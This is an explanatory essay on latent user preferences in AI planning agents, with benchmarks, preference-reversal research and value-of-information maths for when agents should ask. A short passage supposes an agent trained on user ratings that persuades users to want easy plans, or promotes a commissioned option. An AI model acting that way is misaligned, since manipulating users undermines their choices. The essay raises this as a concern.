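# Latent User Preferences in Planning Tasks and Human Control of the Final Plan

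## What is a latent preference in a planning task?

A latent preference is a preference that affects which plan a user would want but does not appear in their request. People now give AI agents whole planning tasks, such as booking a trip, finding a flat or arranging a week of meetings. Their requests are usually short and leave out much of what will decide whether they like the result. An agent that misses these preferences can follow every instruction and still produce a plan that its user would never have picked. If an agent cannot know everything that matters to its user, perhaps the user should have control of the final plan.

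In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to plan three days in Lisbon for under $1,500. She hates 6 a.m. flights but does not say so. She would like a hotel in the centre but would give that up for a quiet one. She wants a view of the sea, but no hotel within her budget has one. She has never heard of the workshop where visitors paint their own tiles, but she wants to go when the agent shows it to her.

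### The terms

An agent here is an AI system that takes actions such as searching, drafting or booking on a user's behalf, and the user is the traveller. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines both terms more broadly. In that paper, an agent is software that contains one or more AI models and acts within some environment, and the user is whoever issues the initial request, human or machine.

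Her trip is a planning task, meaning a task whose result is a set of interdependent choices. A cheap dawn flight leaves money for a better room. A quiet hotel far from the centre makes it harder to get to a nine o'clock workshop. One missed preference can therefore spoil several choices.

The three days and the $1,500 are constraints, conditions that a plan must meet to be usable, so a $1,900 plan is no use to her however good it is. A preference makes one usable plan better than another for this user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y", and it helps to state the traveller's dislikes in that form. Among the plans she can afford, she prefers one that leaves at ten to one that leaves at six. Only she can draw the line between a preference and a constraint. If she had a child to take to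 school at eight, the dawn flight would make the plan unusable.

Researchers do not always draw the line in the same place. *ACCORD* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests shopping and travel agents on simulated users, which are language models that play the user with hidden preferences written in advance. Its scoring separates a goal, such as buying a pair of running shoes, from preferences, and a price cap counts as a preference. For a single purchase the score is

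score = G × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

where G is 1 if the outcome meets the goal and 0 if it does not, and each r, between 0 and 1, measures how well the outcome satisfies one of the user's n preferences. A purchase that meets the goal and satisfies three preferences out of four scores 0.75. The average gives every preference the same weight, which is convenient for a test and wrong about most people. The Lisbon traveller may hate dawn flights far more than she likes tiles.

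A commitment is a step that is hard or impossible to undo, such as paying a non-refundable fare. Drafting an itinerary is not a commitment, so an agent that overlooks the traveller's hatred of early flights can fix the draft in a minute. Once the agent has paid, changing the flight means losing the fare.

### Unspoken and unformed preferences

The traveller's dislike of early flights is an unspoken preference because she already holds it and could state it if asked. Her wish to paint a tile is an unformed preference when she types her request, because she develops it only after seeing the option. Other unformed preferences develop only after the person learns a fact, as when someone finds out that a neighbourhood is very steep and only then cares where the hotel is.

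In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that most agents, and most tests of agents, leave out preferences that users haven't yet formed. These agents and tests usually assume an "expert user" who can state every preference when asked. The paper's counterexample is a novice buying hiking boots, who can give a size, a price and a colour but can't say what lug depth she wants if she has never heard of it. Lugs are the blocks of the tread, and their depth affects which terrain is safe.

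To see whether real shoppers have such gaps, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, participants could answer outright or first ask for examples or an explanation. Although 28% described themselves as very familiar with sweaters, none of the 25 answered all ten questions outright. The study was small, the purchase was imaginary, and some participants may have asked for examples out of curiosity. Still, sweaters are among the most familiar products, and there is much more that a visitor to a foreign city may not know.

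In Saracay and colleagues' model, F is the set of features that bear on the choice, and S_t is the subset about which the user has formed a preference by turn t of the conversation. For an expert user, S_t = F from the start. For everyone else, unspoken preferences concern features in S_t that the user has not mentioned, and unformed preferences concern features in F but outside S_t. The tile workshop starts outside S_t and enters it when the agent shows the workshop to the user. S_t never shrinks in the model. The researchers acknowledge that this is a simplification, since people forget and change their minds.

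The model also gives the user a target item, which fixes what she will want on every feature, including those she has not thought about yet. This may be too simple, because a person's preferences can be incomplete in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes. Sometimes she lacks only knowledge or reflection, and there is exactly one complete ranking for her to discover. Sometimes several rankings would fit, and nothing yet settles which she will adopt. And sometimes the options differ so much in kind that she can never rank them. The traveller's preference about the tile workshop could be incomplete in either of the first two ways. She may love crafts, and anyone who knew her would have guessed that she would want to go. Or she may say yes after a good morning in a museum but would have said no after a long lunch, as we would expect if, as many psychologists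 hold, people construct preferences on the spot.

### Flexible and impossible preferences

Whether a preference is unspoken or unformed depends on what the user has in mind when the agent starts work. Either kind can have two further properties.

A preference is flexible if the user would accept less than full satisfaction of it, perhaps in exchange for something else. The traveller's wish for a central hotel is flexible because quiet would make up for a less central location. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) expresses flexibility as a soft constraint, which is a function that assigns each value of an attribute a number for how badly it violates the preference. For someone who wants a flat of at least 30 square metres but would accept slightly less, the violation might be 0 at 30 square metres or more and rise by 0.2 for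 each missing square metre until it reaches 1 at 25. A flat of 28 square metres would then have a violation of 0.4. For an inflexible preference, the function jumps straight from 0 to 1.

A preference is impossible to satisfy if no available plan satisfies both it and the constraints. Unlike flexibility, which depends on the user, impossibility depends on the constraints and on what is for sale. For example, the traveller could have her sea view if her budget were $3,000.

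Preferences can also be impossible to satisfy together even when each can be satisfied alone. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a student who tells a housing tool only that she wants a low rent, though she also wants an unfurnished place less than ten minutes from the university. Of the seven options, the cheapest is a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs, 17 minutes away, and the one she would like best is an unfurnished studio for 600 francs, five minutes away. None satisfies all three preferences, so she has to trade one against another. A tool given only her rent preference will rank the furnished room first.

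*ACCORD* sorts what users leave unsaid into four categories, and the Lisbon trip has one of each.

| Category in *ACCORD* | In the Lisbon trip | Kind and property | What the simulated user reveals, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecified | No 6 a.m. flight | Unspoken, inflexible | The preference, when the agent asks about it |
| Soft underspecified | A central hotel | Unspoken, flexible | The flexibility, after the agent reports difficulty |
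| Unachievable | A sea view | Unspoken, impossible within the budget | A fallback, after the agent reports that the original wish is unavailable |
| Triggered | The tile workshop | Unformed | The preference, when the agent brings up that very feature |

An agent earns 0 for missing a hard preference and partial credit for missing a soft one, between 0.3 and 0.7 in the travel tasks. It gets full credit for an unachievable preference if it satisfies the fallback. In one sample task, the user wants a flight from New York to San Francisco with an upgrade to business class for under $150, but will accept $200. She would also like a king-size room, though the agent still earns 0.7 for that preference if she doesn't get one. She refuses to fly with three airlines, but says so only if the subject comes up. The average travel task contains about eleven preferences, of which fewer than two are triggered.

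*ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as ones that direct questioning cannot bring out, but this is true only of general questions. If the agent asks the traveller whether she has any activities in mind, she will truthfully say no. Asking "would you like to paint a tile?" also tells her about the activity, and under the benchmark's rules, naming the exact feature is enough for the simulated user to respond. A direct question can therefore work if the agent thinks to mention tiles.

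The four categories also fail to separate when the user forms a preference from whether anything can satisfy it. In the travel tasks, the correct booking satisfies every triggered preference because the benchmark's designers generated the preferences that way. The tasks therefore never include a preference that is both unformed and impossible to satisfy, though real trips do. For example, the agent shows the traveller the tile workshop and she is delighted, but it is full on all three days. She is now disappointed about something she had not heard of a minute earlier, and the agent has to find her the next-best alternative.

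### What does not count as a latent preference

Some gaps in a request look like latent preferences and need different handling.

A latent preference is one the user has not stated, so the agent has no words to interpret. This distinguishes it from an ambiguous instruction, such as a traveller's request for a trip "under $1,500", where the agent has to work out whether she meant to include flights.

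Then there are forgotten facts. Suppose the traveller leaves out her travel date. *ACCORD* opens with a user who asks for a flight and does not mention dates, and treats the omission as a preference that the user forgot to specify. It seems better to count it separately. The agent cannot book anything without a date, so it will run into the gap as soon as it searches for a fare. It can book a 6 a.m. flight without any sign of trouble, and this silence is a large part of what makes latent preferences hard. (If she is free on two weekends and would rather go on the later one, that is a latent preference about dates.)

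A user may also hide a preference on purpose. A traveller who can spend $2,000 might say $1,500 because she expects any planner to spend up to the limit. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated travel-planning tasks, counts indirectness among the normal traits of human requests and notes that people obscure or soften what they want for social or strategic reasons. Much of the indirectness in its tasks is milder than concealment. For example, a user who wants a direct flight talks about her packed schedule, and the agent has to infer the preference. An agent can learn an unspoken preference by asking, but a user who is concealing one will not reveal it when asked, and an agent that digs for it anyway is working against the user's choice. Viappiani and colleagues use "hidden preferences" to mean only preferences that the user has not stated, with no suggestion of secrecy.

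### Information and authority

In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) say that many uses of agents require a human because of latent preferences, domain expertise or the need for control, even where the agent could do much of the work. The abstract of the paper they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives the same three reasons.

The researchers joined the reasons with an "or", but the experiments cover them unevenly. Travel planning represents latent preferences, writing the related-work section of a research paper represents domain knowledge, and analysing tables of data represents cases where people and agents bring different expertise. No task isolates the need for control, which appears only in episodes the researchers noticed along the way, such as an agent waiting for approval before changing a plan or asking before installing a software package.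 Users rated the jointly made travel plan above the autonomous agent's in 86% of cases, which is evidence that people contribute something useful to plans but doesn't show who should decide.

The claim that the agent lacks information only the user can supply is different from the claim that the user should have the power to accept, change or reject the plan before the agent makes any commitment. People often infer the user's authority from the agent's lack of information, but that inference is not valid.

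Suppose the Lisbon trip is for work and the traveller's employer is paying. The agent asks her questions about flights, hotels and noise that only she can answer, then sends the itinerary to the company's travel manager, who approves it. The information claim is true of her, but the manager makes the final decision. She could reasonably complain if the manager ignored her answers, but having that information does not make the decision hers.

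Designers can build this separation into an agent. Feng and colleagues describe five roles for a user, including the consultant, who supplies preferences and feedback while the agent takes the lead, and the approver, who gives consent. A consultant may be unable to take over the work or edit it directly, and must request changes instead. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

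The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. Writing in Cato Unbound (2006) against the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Some further principle has to connect knowing with ruling, and Estlund doubted that any principle favouring the experts would be acceptable to the wide range of reasonable people who would have to live under it. He was writing about law, which the state enforces by coercion. Much less is at stake in a hotel booking, but the inference has the same gap. The traveller does not get the last word merely because she knows what she likes, so an agent would not get it merely by coming to know her tastes better than she does.

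On a private trip, the traveler should arguably have the final say because she is paying, the three days are hers, and she will be the one standing in the airport at 4 a.m. These reasons don't depend on what she knows. If her authority rested only on her knowledge, it would weaken with every preference the agent learned.

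## Do people have these preferences before anyone asks?

When the agent showed the Lisbon traveller the tile workshop, she wanted to go. She may already have wanted something like it, or the agent may have helped create the preference. If agents help create the preferences they are meant to satisfy, it is harder to say what it would mean for an agent to get those preferences wrong.

### Three accounts

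The simplest account is that people store their preferences and only need to retrieve them. In *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter that dates from 1980, the decision researchers Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein call this "an article of faith" among people who study values and choices. On this view, people have reasonably well-defined opinions even if they have never put them into words, and careful questions bring those opinions out without changing them. The traveller's dislike of early flights fits this account well. She has taken such flights, remembers hating them, and would tell a friend so or note it on a booking form.

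On a second account, a preference is a disposition that shows when the right option appears. Sugar is soluble even while it is dry. Similarly, before the traveller had heard of the workshop, it could already have been true that she would want to paint a tile if she were offered the chance. She had no opinion to retrieve, but her reaction was already settled. Saracay and colleagues' model fits this account because its target item is fixed.

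The third account is that people construct preferences when they have to choose, and that the result depends partly on how the choice is presented. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argue in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because they can process only so much information, and that they build preferences with strategies that vary with the task. Simon et al. (2008) note that people are often unsure of their preferences, hold inconsistent ones and change them while deciding. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, applies the account to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgery, so it need not cover every taste a person has.

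Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) say in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and must build specific preferences from more basic values. The traveller may have enjoyed making things by hand since childhood. If so, she formed that value long ago but worked out her preference about the workshop in a few seconds.

These accounts make different predictions. If the traveller has stored a preference, she can state it before she sees any options, and her answer should not depend on how the agent asks. If she only has a disposition, she can't state it in advance, but she should react the same way whether the agent shows her the workshop first or last. If she constructs the preference, the order of the options or the type of question could change her answer.

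### A preference reversal, step by step

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) compared two ways of asking people which of two bets they valued more. In the most careful of its three experiments, the experimenter tested 14 male undergraduates one at a time and paid them according to their winnings.

Each student saw six pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was safe, with a high chance of a modest win, and the other was a long shot, with a lower chance of a bigger win. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. The long shot gave an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. On average they were worth almost the same:

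safe bet: (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 ≈ 386 points

long shot: (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36 ≈ 385 points

The student first chose which bet in each pair he would rather play. He did this three times, with the bets in a different order each time. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier choices and asked for a final, binding choice.

Next, the student named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet. A roulette wheel then set a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the counteroffer, and otherwise he played it. Under this rule, he did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him, because he might miss an acceptable offer if he named more and might have to sell for too little if he named less. He priced every bet three times, and again only the last answer counted.

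In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, Lichtenstein interviews one student about the pair of bets above. The student chose the safe bet all three times. He then priced it at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. Although he preferred to play the safe bet, his last answer was that he wanted 150 points more to give up the long shot.

Someone could exploit this pattern by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and then buying the safe bet back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and have no bet, and they could repeat the trades.

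Most of the students did something similar. Six of the 14 put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet, and another five did so sometimes. Of all the final answers, 32% combined a choice of the safe bet with a higher price for the long shot, while 5% showed the opposite reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless mistakes could explain this by modelling students who had one true ranking and sometimes misreported it. In the version closest to the data, the two reversals should have been equally common.

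They concluded that people think about a bet differently when they price it than when they choose between bets. Someone naming a price starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downwards, usually by too little, so the 1,600 points raise his price. When he chooses between two bets, he can compare their odds directly. One student explained that his view of the long shot changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

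Other experiments found the same effect. In an earlier experiment with imaginary payoffs, 127 of 173 students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the comparison in a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Slovic reports that for one typical pair, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. He also describes an experiment by Irwin and colleagues in which 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer.

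An agent planning a trip could have the same problem. It might ask the traveller how much extra she would pay for a quiet hotel, or show her two hotels and ask her to pick one. The price question draws her attention to money, so the two methods could lead to different bookings.

I would not conclude that the traveller has no stored preferences at all. She would probably choose a ten o'clock flight over a six o'clock one at the same price however the agent asked. The bets in each pair were very close in value and unlike most things that people buy. The students did not feel indifferent, though, since in the experiment with imaginary payoffs they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they reversed them. The reversals are also compatible with dispositions, because a student could have been disposed all along to choose one bet and put a higher price on the other. But then his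 preference depends on the question as well as the options.

### How travellers and professionals plan

Planning a real trip takes much longer than choosing a bet, and people learn about their options as they go. In *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight travellers and nine human travel agents (called "professionals" below) about how they plan trips.

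The travellers, aged 21 to 38, each described a recent trip. They then thought aloud as they planned a trip they had been considering, using Google's chatbot Gemini and Tripadvisor's trip planner for about half an hour each. None had planned a trip with AI before. The professionals had from two to more than 40 years' experience, and seven of the nine specialised in leisure travel. They took the interviewers through a recent plan for a client and explained how they had made it.

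Sun and colleagues sort constraints and preferences into three categories by where they come from. External factors come from the destination, such as the whale-watching season that led one traveller to change her dates. Internal factors come from the traveller. Of two people returning to cities they knew, one hoped to relive old memories and the other wanted to avoid places she had already explored. Integrative factors come from the way the parts of a plan fit together. One traveller told a tool that he was interested in museums and got four museum visits in three days, which each matched his stated interest but together were more than he wanted.

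The researchers also identified 11 recurring actions. The first four in the table bring out constraints and preferences, the next five apply them to a plan, and the last two manage the options that remain.

| Action | What travellers or professionals did | What the AI tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Stated wishes in forms, filters and searches, though one traveller could not describe the kind of hotel she liked | Required precise wording |
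| Discovering | Read the itineraries of similar people, such as others travelling with parents | Summarised a few options; one traveller would have missed a famous zoo |
| Inferring | Asked about memorable trips and worked out what had mattered | Did not seem to travellers to infer unstated needs |
| Refining | Asked whether "hiking" meant paved paths or mountain trails | Offered biking trails to someone who wanted short trails |
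| Visualising | Marked fixed times, bookings and children's naps | Listed highlights and minor activities in the same way |
| Anchoring | Scheduled the most important activity, then built around it | Gemini put leisure activities in conference hours |
| Referencing | Showed clients how a plan reflected their interests | Rarely explained recommendations |
| Evaluating | Questioned unrealistic wishes, such as a four-day trip to the Maldives | Usually accepted requests at face value |
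| Detecting conflicts | Looked for requests that contradicted each other | Gemini added a southern waterfall to a trip meant for the north |
| Curating options | Made a short list from what they had learned about a client | Tripadvisor selected places from the initial keywords |
| Deferring decisions | Left restaurants open until the day | Sometimes produced rigid itineraries |

The tools often produced an itinerary too quickly, but they did ask some questions. Gemini prompted users to describe the sights they wanted, and Tripadvisor had them pick interests from a list. Both requests are hard for people who don't yet know what they want. The professionals also used forms but found that clients often ignored them or left them incomplete, so they relied on conversation. One professional always asked new clients about a memorable experience from a past trip. When some clients described a unique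 meal in Paris, she concluded that food was very important to them. This is a good question because people can answer it without knowing anything about their next destination.

The interviews contain examples that fit each account. A mother looking for child-friendly restaurants rejected one as soon as she read a review calling it noisy, because noise would probably scare her child. She already knew what mattered and only needed a fact about the restaurant. The traveller who could not describe her ideal hotel preferred to browse until she recognised one she liked, which looks like a disposition. She also became interested in autumn leaves after seeing a picture of red maples while planning a trip to Japan. She may have been disposed to like them, or she may have built the interest around the first striking picture she saw. An interview can't settle this, since nobody showed her the options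 in a different order.

The study's evidence about the tools is weaker than its evidence about the travellers. Seventeen people is a small sample, and the researchers recruited the travellers through their own university. The tools date from the summer of 2024, so today's agents may not have the same faults, and half an hour is much less than people usually spend planning a trip. The comparison may also favour the professionals, because the researchers invited people with good reviews and relied on their descriptions of their own work. They watched the tools make mistakes, but did not watch the professionals with clients. Still, the travellers' difficulty in saying what they wanted does not depend on which version of Gemini they used.

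### Can a request contain everything?

Even a careful traveller may be unable to write a complete request, and one could argue that nobody can. The argument has four premises:

1. Which plan is best for a user depends on her preferences among particular options and combinations of options.
2. She learns about some of these options and combinations only during planning.
3. She cannot state a preference about an option or combination before she learns about it.
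4. Her initial request contains only what she can state when she writes it.

It follows that her request leaves out some of the preferences on which the best plan depends.

The second premise is compatible with all three accounts, and Sun and colleagues' interviews support it. The traveller with four museum visits could not have objected to that combination before he saw it. The fourth premise is close to a definition. The first raises no problem for the stored and dispositional accounts, but a defender of the construction account will ask which preferences it refers to, since a user might construct different ones in different conversations.

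The accounts differ most on the third premise. If people store preferences, the premise is false as it stands, because a stored preference can be general enough to cover things a person has never heard of. The Lisbon traveller might write that she enjoys any workshop where she can make something. With enough such statements, a request could in principle contain everything, though nobody would want to write one that long. The dispositional account supports the premise, since she can't report a reaction she hasn't had, although she might predict it. The constructive account supports it more strongly, since she can't report a preference she hasn't constructed, and even the preferences in her request may change when she sees real options.

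I think the argument works for most trips to unfamiliar places, but "no request" is too strong. Someone who asks to repeat last year's holiday, with the same hotel in the same week, may have left nothing out. The conclusion is also only about what the request contains. An agent could fill some of the gaps from the user's past bookings, and the argument doesn't show that the user should have final control.

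### If preferences are constructed, can an agent get them wrong?

Suppose the Lisbon traveller, offered the workshop and a museum, would choose whichever the agent mentioned first. There may then seem to be no fact about which she prefers, and so nothing for the agent to get right.

This may be true of the workshop and the museum but not of the whole trip. Let R be the set of rankings of the available plans that the traveller would endorse after learning the relevant facts, under any reasonable way of presenting them. A plan is a mistake if every ranking in R places the same available alternative above it. If R contains only one ranking, every plan below the top is a mistake, but if it contains several, more than one plan may be acceptable. The traveller's rankings disagree about the workshop and the museum, so the agent could book either. But they all place a ten o'clock flight above a six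 o'clock one at the same price, so the agent would be wrong to book the earlier flight.

An agent can also help someone construct a preference well or badly. Slovic quotes a proposal he made with Gregory and Lichtenstein that people who measure values should work as architects, building an expression of value that a person can defend, and "not as archaeologists". An agent working this way might tell the traveller how long the workshop lasts and what she would have to give up to attend. It would serve her badly if it showed her one attractive photograph and took her first reaction as final.

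An agent can test whether a preference is firm by changing the order of the options and checking whether the traveller still makes the same choice. This test is useful, but an unstable preference can pass it. The student in the betting experiment chose the safe bet three times in different orders, yet his preference reversed when the experimenter asked for a price. An agent should therefore also vary the type of question, at least before an expensive commitment. If the traveller's answers still agree, the agent has more reason to rely on them.

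Another test is whether the user still endorses her preference after learning more of the relevant facts. Lichtenstein and Slovic came close to running this test in interviews with 11 of the students who had reversed their preferences. The experimenter explained the inconsistency and invited the students to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how someone could use their answers to drain their points. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. But the experimenter pressed harder when a student resisted, so some may have given in without changing their minds. An agent should supply the missing facts without arguing for an answer.

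People can also learn to be consistent. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in experimental markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The markets may have helped people discover what they had wanted all along, or trained them to want something consistent, and the result fits both explanations.

### When asking changes the answer

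A related objection is that an agent can't ask about preferences without influencing them. If asking students to price two bets instead of choosing between them can reverse how they rank the bets, changing an agent's questions might alter a traveller's plans. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, cite earlier work in which robots' help affected people's final decisions. They did not test this effect themselves, but they conclude that a robot should keep checking what a person's goals are.

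Doctors face a similar difficulty with informed consent, in which the doctor supplies information and the patient decides. Slovic describes the philosopher MacLean's argument that if patients construct their preferences while the doctor is explaining the options, the doctor is doing more than supplying information. MacLean concluded that doctors should accept this role consciously and avoid dominating the patient. He offered no simple rules for doing so, but thought it would take a more involved conversation than patients usually get.

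Training could make the problem worse for AI agents. If a developer rewards an agent for high user ratings, the agent could earn them by finding plans that suit its users, or by persuading users to want plans that are easy to find. A test with simulated users would miss this difference if their hidden preferences were fixed in advance, as they are in *ACCORD*, because the agent could reveal or overlook those preferences but not create new ones.

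An agent that keeps quiet still influences its user, though. One traveller in Sun and colleagues' study noticed that Gemini had left out a famous zoo that appeared in an ordinary Google search. Without the search, the traveller could not have formed a preference about visiting it. An agent that plans a trip has to show some options and omit others, and its user will form preferences about those she sees.

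Her agreement is good evidence of what she wants only if she would still accept the agent's influence once she understood it. If the tile studio pays the agent's developer a commission, and the agent showed her the workshop first for that reason, the agent should tell her about the commission and show her some other workshops. If she still wants to paint a tile there, the agent has introduced her to something she likes. If she loses interest, her first answer was poor evidence of what she wanted, since she agreed only because it was easy.

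This test has a weakness, because the agent may also choose which further facts she hears. She could check the important ones elsewhere, as some travellers in the study did when they looked up places the tools had recommended. Waiting to see whether she enjoys the trip is not a reliable substitute for the test. Slovic suggests that a strong rationale for a decision can protect a person from regret, so an agent that is good at giving reasons could leave her content with a plan she would have rejected if she had seen the alternatives.

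## When should an agent ask instead of guessing?

An agent needs a way to tell which questions are worth the Lisbon traveller's time. Asking her about every flight, hotel and workshop before booking anything would give her work that she went to an agent partly to avoid, and questions can shape her preferences as well as reveal them.

### What a question is worth

Value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. To calculate it for a question, the agent works out which plan it would choose after each possible answer and averages the values of those plans, weighted by the probability of each answer. It then subtracts the expected value of the plan it would choose without asking. The agent should ask if the difference outweighs the burden of the question on the user.

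*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply it to AI assistants. In symbols,

V(q) = Σ_a P(a) × max_y E[U(y) | a] − max_y E[U(y)]

where q is the question, a is a possible answer, y is a plan, and U(y) is what the plan is worth to the user.

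Suppose the agent has found two plans for a trip to Lisbon. Plan A has a 6 a.m. flight and a better hotel, and plan B has a 10 a.m. flight. Which plan is better depends on whether the traveller minds early flights.

| | She does not mind | She minds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 20 |
| Plan B | 60 | 80 |

If the agent thinks there is a 0.7 chance that she does not mind, then without asking it expects

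plan A: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76

plan B: 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66

so its best guess is plan A, worth 76. If it asks first, it can book plan A when she does not mind and plan B when she does:

asking: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94

Asking yields 94 points and guessing yields 76, so the question is worth 18 points. If the chance that she does not mind were 0.95, asking would yield 99 and guessing 96, so the question would be worth only 3.

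Asking is most useful when the chance is 0.6, because the two plans are then equally good guesses and the answer adds 24 points. If answering is as bad for her as losing 5 points, the agent should ask whenever the chance is between 0.125 and about 0.92. A rule such as "ask when you are less than 80% sure" doesn't account for how much a wrong guess would matter. The agent might be just as unsure whether she prefers tea or coffee at breakfast, but a wrong guess there would do her very little harm.

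*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares weighing a question's expected gain against the user's effort with confidence thresholds and other methods. In flight booking, online shopping, medical diagnosis and 20 Questions, this approach matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions required a lot of effort from the user.

The calculation also depends on the user being able to answer. If the traveller has no idea whether she would mind, her reply can't change the plan and the question is worth nothing. If she gives the right answer only four times in five, the expected result after asking falls from 94 to 84.8, and the question is worth 8.8 instead of 18. Unformed preferences can make answers unreliable in this way, since a traveller who hasn't yet thought about the options may say something she would later take back.

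In planning tasks, two questions can be useful together even if neither is useful alone. Suppose a hotel is worth 60 to a traveller, and a villa on the coast is worth 100 if she is willing both to drive and to cook, and nothing otherwise. Each has a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. If the agent learns only that she will drive, or only that she will cook, the villa's expected worth rises from 25 to 50, so the agent still books the hotel. But if it asks both questions, it can book the villa when she says yes to both, which raises the expected result from 60 to 70. An agent that values its questions one at a time would ask neither. M R and colleagues make the general point that a question can be useful because of the further questions it makes worth asking.

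### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The traveller has at least requested a trip. Sometimes an agent must also guess whether its user wants anything done at all. This was the problem for LookOut, a Microsoft scheduling assistant from the 1990s that looked in people's email for signs that they wanted to arrange a meeting. The rule that Horvitz (1999) set out in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* compares the expected utility of acting, of asking and of doing nothing. For acting, with p as the probability that the user has the goal,

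EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

and the other two options have formulas of the same form. The system picks whichever option has the highest expected utility.

Suppose a friend emails the traveller to suggest lunch on Thursday. The agent could add the lunch to her calendar.

| | She wants it in her calendar | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adds it | 100 | 0 |
| The agent asks | 80 | 60 |
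| The agent does nothing | 0 | 100 |

Adding the lunch has an expected utility of 100p, asking has 60 + 20p, and doing nothing has 100 − 100p. The agent should therefore do nothing if p is below 1/3, ask if p is between 1/3 and 3/4, and add the lunch if p is above 3/4. Both thresholds depend on the stakes. If the restaurant required a non-refundable deposit, and an unwanted booking were worth −200 instead of 0, the threshold for adding the lunch would rise to about 0.93.

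Under Horvitz's rule, asking can also be worse than staying silent. A question interrupts someone who may not have wanted help, so it scores only 60 in the right-hand column.

Lindsay, Craenen and Petrick (2021), in *Within Task Preference Elicitation in Net Benefit Planning*, put this annoyance into the planning itself. In their approach a question is an action with a cost, just like a walk to the next landmark, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest net benefit:

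net benefit = utility of the final state − cost of the actions − cost of the questions

The resulting plan branches on the user's answers. In the main example, a robot guide shows a visitor around a town without knowing whether she likes outdoor, educational or social activities. A stop at the pub is worth 40 to someone who likes social activities and 20 to someone who doesn't. The guide can ask about a type of activity when it reaches a landmark of that type, so the question comes up naturally during the tour. The planner includes the question only if the answer could raise the value of the remaining stops by more than the penalty for asking.

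Many planners simplify uncertain problems by treating each unknown as something they can choose, which fails badly when the planner needs to decide whether to ask. Such a planner would take the visitor to the pub and assume that she likes social activities, since this gives its plan the best score, and it would never ask her. Lindsay and colleagues had to restate the problem so that a stop added less to the score if the planner had not checked whether the visitor would like it.

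In four simulated domains, their planner reduced total cost, which includes the utility a plan missed, by 6.6% to 9.9% compared with a planner that could not ask. In the tour and in a bartending task, the simulated users who liked the fewest things gained the most. The gains were generally larger when the planner could ask at any time than when it had to wait for a suitable moment. The experiments show that a planner can weigh the annoyance of a question against its benefit, but they do not show how annoying real people find the questions, because the researchers made up the users and their utilities.

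### How many questions, and for whom?

The answer to one question can also help an agent guess the answers to others. If the traveller chooses a museum over a café, the agent can infer that she would probably like a historic church too. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models this situation mathematically, with vacation planning as one of its examples.

The model makes these assumptions:

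- A plan involves n yes-or-no choices, and the user has a preference about each.
- Users belong to one of two clusters with opposite tastes. A user is in the larger cluster with probability α.
- Each of her preferences departs from her cluster's with probability p, which is below one half and independent of her other preferences.
- The agent knows α and p but not which cluster she is in. It can ask about individual choices but cannot ask which cluster she belongs to.
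- She answers k questions truthfully, and the agent guesses the rest.

Her utility is

U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Each question costs exactly as much as one more correct choice is worth. Asking about the museum therefore gains a point and loses a point, and the question pays off only through what it reveals about the other choices.

Suppose there are ten choices and the clusters are the same size. An agent that asks nothing gets half of them right, for a utility of 5. If p is 0.1, one answer lets it guess each of the other nine with 82% accuracy, and utility rises to 9 × 0.82 = 7.38. The agent should stop there, because a second question would not raise the accuracy. Two answers that agree help exactly as much as two that disagree hurt. If p is 0.4, one answer gives only 52% accuracy and a utility of 4.68, so the agent should ask nothing. Tastes are then so mixed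 that knowing one preference barely helps predict the others.

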